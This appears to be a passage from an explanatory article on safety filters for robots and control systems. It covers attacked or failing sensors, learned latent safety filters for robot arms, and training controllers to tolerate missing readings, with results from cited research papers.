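The number of groups to check is p! / (s!(p − s)!), which grows quickly when both p and s increase. If the pattern-based method had to cover every choice of s bad sensors, it would also need a Kalman filter for every pair of patterns.

| Sensors | Bad sensors allowed | Groups to check | Kalman filters, including pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
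| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 36 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 1,596 |
| 11 | 5 | 462 | 106,953 |
| 21 | 10 | 352,716 | About 62 billion |

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) shows that recovering a system's state when some sensors are attacked is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But an efficient method exists if the motion splits into independent parts, called modes, and at least 2s + 1 sensors can each determine any given mode, where s is the maximum number of attacked sensors. The good sensors then outnumber the attacked ones for each mode, so a majority vote finds the right answer.

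*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this vote to cases where bad sensors may be in the majority. In one simulation, five of 11 sensors were bad, and each mode could be determined from only nine of the 11. At least four of those nine had to be good, so the filter kept any value with four or more votes. That left at most two values for each of the four modes, and so at most 16 combinations, compared with 462 groups of sensors.

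The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of modes. The paper's fastest method therefore takes the most dangerous value for each mode and assumes that they all occur together, without checking whether that combination is possible. This can make the filter too cautious but never too permissive. In the simulation, the fast filter kept the system safe, as the exact filters did, but it changed the controller's commands more and kept the system farther from the boundary.

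### When too many sensors fail together

A larger s makes the filter more cautious, as it did for the inspection drone, but an s that is too small can lead to a crash. Suppose the wall is 10 m away, the drone's filter assumes at most one bad sensor, and the readings are 10.0, 40.0 and 40.1 m. The two bad sensors agree, so the filter discards the good one, as the A321's computers did on Lufthansa flight 1829. The filter then allows the drone to fly toward the wall at almost 40 m/s.

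If the bad sensors also disagree with each other, no group is consistent, which shows that the assumption has failed. The filter needs a separate check for this because the published quadrotor algorithm adds a safety condition for each consistent group. With no consistent groups, it would have no conditions to apply and would pass on the controller's command unchanged.

If a fault affects all the sensors, there are no good ones to compare against. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an alarm that goes off when the readings differ from a model's predictions by more than a threshold. The paper then calculates how far the estimated state could drift from the true one without triggering the alarm.

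In one simulated example, the error bound was about 1.22 in normal operation and 19.37 when all the sensors could be wrong. A filter that used the normal bound let the system enter the unsafe region without triggering an alarm. A filter that used the larger bound kept the system safe, but its margin was nearly 16 times as wide, even when nothing was wrong.

Lowering the alarm threshold would reduce the possible error but cause more false alarms. Engineers can also make the estimator rely less on its sensors, which limits the harm from false readings but usually makes the estimate less accurate in normal operation.

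A bound of this kind exists only for systems that are stable without feedback, such as a heated tank that gradually returns to room temperature. The effects of old errors fade in such systems. In an unstable system, such as a balancing Segway, even a small error can keep growing, so no finite margin is enough. Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilizing an unstable machine with a local controller, but that controller needs measurements that the fault doesn't affect.

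## A robot arm whose shield is learned from camera images

For the shields described so far, engineers defined the possible states and marked the unsafe ones. This is hard for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of candy without spilling any. The state would have to include the shape of the soft bag and the position of every piece of candy, and no one has good equations for how these move. However, anyone can tell from a photo that candy has spilled.

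In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a shield from camera images and called it a latent safety filter.

### Predicting a spill

The method has four steps:

1. A neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. From z and the arm's action a, it learns to predict the next latent state z′. The training data for the candy bag came from 1,300 recorded runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely, and 150 in which it spilled candy.
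2. People label the images that show spilled candy. From these labels, a second network learns a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe situations and negative for failures.
3. A third network learns a value V(z) that shows whether the arm can still avoid a failure.
4. While the arm is working, the shield predicts the result of each proposed action. If V of the predicted state is below a small positive threshold, the shield substitutes an action chosen to make V as high as possible.

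The value in step 3 should satisfy

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

This makes V(z) the lowest score that will occur from now on if the arm acts as well as possible. If V(z) is negative, a failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has spilled yet. In one simulated test, an arm bumped two standing blocks while reaching for a third. The blocks had fallen over by step 28, but V(z) was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

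The car that might lose sight of an obstacle used a similar value, computed on a grid. A latent state of the candy bag contains about 98,000 numbers, far too many for a grid. The third network therefore learns V by trial and error within the world model's predictions, without further real spills.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. They chose 250 starting states from which the car could avoid a crash. The image-based shield prevented a crash in 240 of these cases, compared with 246 for a shield trained on the car's true position.

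For the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations of lifting a bag from its closed end, with the opening sealed. When tested on an open bag, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the shield and in four of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one piece fell out. The shield didn't hinder a good controller, which spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without it. Fifteen runs is a small sample, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the bad controller's spill rate with the shield is wide, from 8% to 55%.

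### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

The same shield worked with Skittles bags in new colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The world model had probably learned how Skittles bags move and made wrong predictions for the M&M's bags.

A world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous situation will end safely. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car heading into a danger zone that no training run had entered. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place, so a shield based on that prediction would let the car continue.

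Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. For the robot arm, five additional networks learn to predict the next latent state, each from different random starting values. They tend to agree where there is plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere. The shield measures this disagreement as

u = H(average of the five predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where each prediction is a probability distribution and H measures how spread out it is. If all five networks predict that a block could fall to either side, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large. The shield counts any transition with u above a threshold as a failure when it computes V, so it also steers away from situations that lead to unfamiliar ones.

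Conformal prediction sets the threshold using runs held out from training, 30 of them for a task with a tower of Jenga blocks. This guarantees at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new run of the same kind stay below the threshold. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the shield mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one. Calibrating that would require examples of unfamiliar situations, which no one has recorded.

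In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Shield | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids high disagreement u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also avoids high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

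The last shield didn't separate randomness from unfamiliarity. It had slightly fewer failures than the shield based on u but left many more runs unfinished.

The researchers used a real arm to replay 50 recorded movement sequences that had knocked over the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the shield for known failures and in 8% with the new shield. The test counted only collapses, so a shield that froze the arm would have scored even better. In a separate demonstration, however, a person controlling the arm through the new shield could still tilt and pull out blocks.

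Avoiding unfamiliar situations helps most when the training data include few failures. In tests with the simulated car, the researchers varied the number of random runs in the training data, some of which entered the danger zone. With no random runs, the shield for known failures was no better than chance at telling safe states from unsafe ones (50% balanced accuracy), while the new shield reached 84%. With 1,000 random runs, both reached 97%.

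If even the substitute action leads to an unfamiliar situation, Seo and colleagues have the arm halt and ask for help. In their demonstration, the arm kept working when the target block had a new color but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a reasonable fallback for an arm beside a wooden tower, but less so when stopping could be dangerous, such as when the arm is holding a pan over a flame.

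### Heat that a color camera can't register

Disagreement between networks reveals a gap in the training data, but it may not reveal a hazard that none of the images show. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using an arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The shield had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It did so in all 20 trials with a color camera and a thermal camera, but left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with only the color camera.

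Kim and colleagues estimated that color images remove 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, while thermal images remove 80%. A simple classifier was right for 87% of color images, but this accuracy overstates how useful the color camera is, because the classifier was right mainly because most images showed safe wax.

The researchers then trained a world model that received only color images but had to predict the thermal images as well. The robot no longer needed a thermal camera after training, and its shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The color images still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about the temperature, but the training apparently taught the world model that lifting a pan cools it. The shield therefore chose the right action but still timed it poorly. It usually lifted the pan earlier than the shield with the thermal camera did, and at much more variable temperatures,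 which would leave some food underheated.

In a second task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill only after it had happened. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had estimated the risk at below 20%. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues made up for the lack of a touch sensor with a stricter threshold. Using 50 recorded spills, they calibrated each shield to let through about 12% of spills. The camera-only shield then had to block any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more, while the shield with the touch sensor could allow up to 24%. With a full bottle, both let the arm spill rice in 14% of trials. But the camera-only shield also blocked most harmless movements. When the bottle was empty, it allowed pouring in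 18% of trials, while the other shield allowed it in 60%.

### An obstacle lost in compression

A hazard can also be clearly visible in the image but missing from the latent state. World models learn to keep information that helps them predict the next latent state, and an obstacle that never moves may not help much. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The block appeared in every image, but the world model's latent states were almost identical wherever the block was.

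The researchers compared three ways of using the safety labels. One trains a classifier on the finished world model, another adds the labels to the world model's own training, and the third trains a separate, smaller image network on the labels alone. They calibrated each shield to miss about 2% of hazards.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
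|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate network | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

To calculate the overlap, the researchers grouped similar latent states and actions, then measured the share of safe examples that fell in a group with at least one hazard. A shield that makes one decision per group must block at least this share of the safe examples to catch every recorded hazard. The shields in the table could make finer distinctions, so they blocked fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

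With the separate network, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a shield. The share of runs that ended at a wall fell from 37% without a shield to 6%, and the share that ended at the block fell from 11% to 1%.

As with the taxiing aircraft, the calibrated rate is only an average. All three shields missed about 2% of hazards overall, but the shield built on the unchanged world model missed 15.3% of those caused by the block. It still met its overall target because walls caused most of the hazards, and the ball's position was enough to predict those. The calibration also used random actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to actions chosen by the planner.

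A separate network can recover only information that is in the image, so it would have helped with the block but not with the temperature of the wax.

### What remains of the guarantee

Unlike a shield computed from a hand-written model, a latent safety filter has no safety proof even if its world model is perfect, because the failure score and V are also learned approximations. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation lacks formal assurances for this reason. Calibration replaces part of the proof with a statistical limit, which for the rice bottle is a limit on how often the shield lets a spill through. This limit holds only if new attempts resemble the 50 recorded ones.

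The method also needs examples of failure. The researchers could spill candy 150 times and collapse a Jenga tower 90 times with little harm, but they couldn't injure people to collect examples. Without examples of failure, the shield has to recognize danger by unfamiliarity alone. In the block-pulling task, a shield trained only on successful runs still failed 28% of the time.

Learned shields therefore make the most sense for hazards that are hard to put into equations and do little harm when they occur, such as spills and toppled objects. Reducing spills from 11 runs in 15 to four is a real improvement when the robot is handling candy, but four spills would be unacceptable with boiling oil. If engineers can write the rule down, as with a minimum distance from people, a hand-written shield gives a much stronger guarantee. A robot could use both kinds and take only actions that both allow,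 although there may not always be such an action, as with the small shields for parts of a grid.

The learned approach lets people describe a hazard by showing it. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can give a robot that is already running an image of what to avoid.

### Controllers that tolerate missing readings

Engineers can train the controller itself to cope with sensor failures instead of adding a shield. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) do this by hiding sensor readings during training.

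*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) applies the idea to a controller that shapes the hot plasma in a fusion device. The researchers tested it in a simulator, disabling the 33 of 114 sensors that were broken at the DIII-D facility. A controller trained with 30% of readings missing at random had an average shape error of 4.1 cm. One trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing had an error of 3.4 cm, but it had learned to handle only that set. Training with 10% of readings missing led to an error of 5.4 cm, so training has to include roughly as many failures as the real machine will have.

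*When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller a memory so it can infer missing readings from earlier ones. The researchers added several kinds of memory to the learning algorithm PPO and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots.

The fault model divides the sensors into three groups. A group could be sensors that share a power line. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability 1% and a working group with probability 55%. A failed sensor or group recovers with probability 90%. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working, which happens about 61% of the time.

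When all sensors worked, a simple network without memory often earned the most reward. A Transformer, which can directly compare all the observations in its recent history, did best when sensors failed. Memory alone wasn't enough, since a variant that first processed each sensor's history separately did badly.

These faults are frequent but mild. With a 90% chance of recovery at each step, a group's outage lasts only 1.1 steps on average, so the last good reading is usually one step old. The controller also receives a signal that marks each missing reading, so it didn't have to handle plausible false readings like those the A321's frozen vanes gave for almost an hour. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) addresses faulty readings more directly by rejecting sensor input that is surprising under a world model, which preserved performance in simulated driving.

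### Why a limit on lost reward doesn't ensure safety

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward sensor failures can cost. The average loss is at most

L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ) · Σ (1 − pᵢ) · hᵢ

where the sum runs over all sensors, pᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π is the most that the controller's actions can change per unit of change in the readings, and L_Q is the most that future reward can change per unit of change in the action. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. In the experiments it was 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 100. Halving the time that every sensor is out of service halves the bound, and so does making the controller half as sensitive to its readings.

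For a single run, the theorem adds an allowance for bad luck that grows with the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps until the robot's current situation and sensor faults stop affecting what happens later. With γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the allowance reaches its cap when τ is about nine steps. The cap equals the loss if every sensor failed at the worst moment of every step, so the theorem rules out very little for systems with a longer mixing time.

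Even a tight bound on lost reward would not directly limit the risk of physical harm. Suppose sensor failures can reduce a robot's expected reward by at most 10 points. If the designers set the penalty for a fall at 1,000 points, the bound permits a 1% chance of falling. If they set it at 20 points, the bound permits a 50% chance, although the fall is just as dangerous. The bound also measures the loss relative to the same controller with working sensors, so it doesn't count accidents that this controller would have caused anyway.

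The proof also assumes that sensors fail independently of what the robot is doing. In practice, the same event can disable a sensor and create the danger, as ice did for Air France 447. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* reports that signal dropouts in fusion devices cluster just before a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma. When the researchers corrupted the readings from those final moments, the prediction error of one network with memory more than tripled as its memory filled with bad data.
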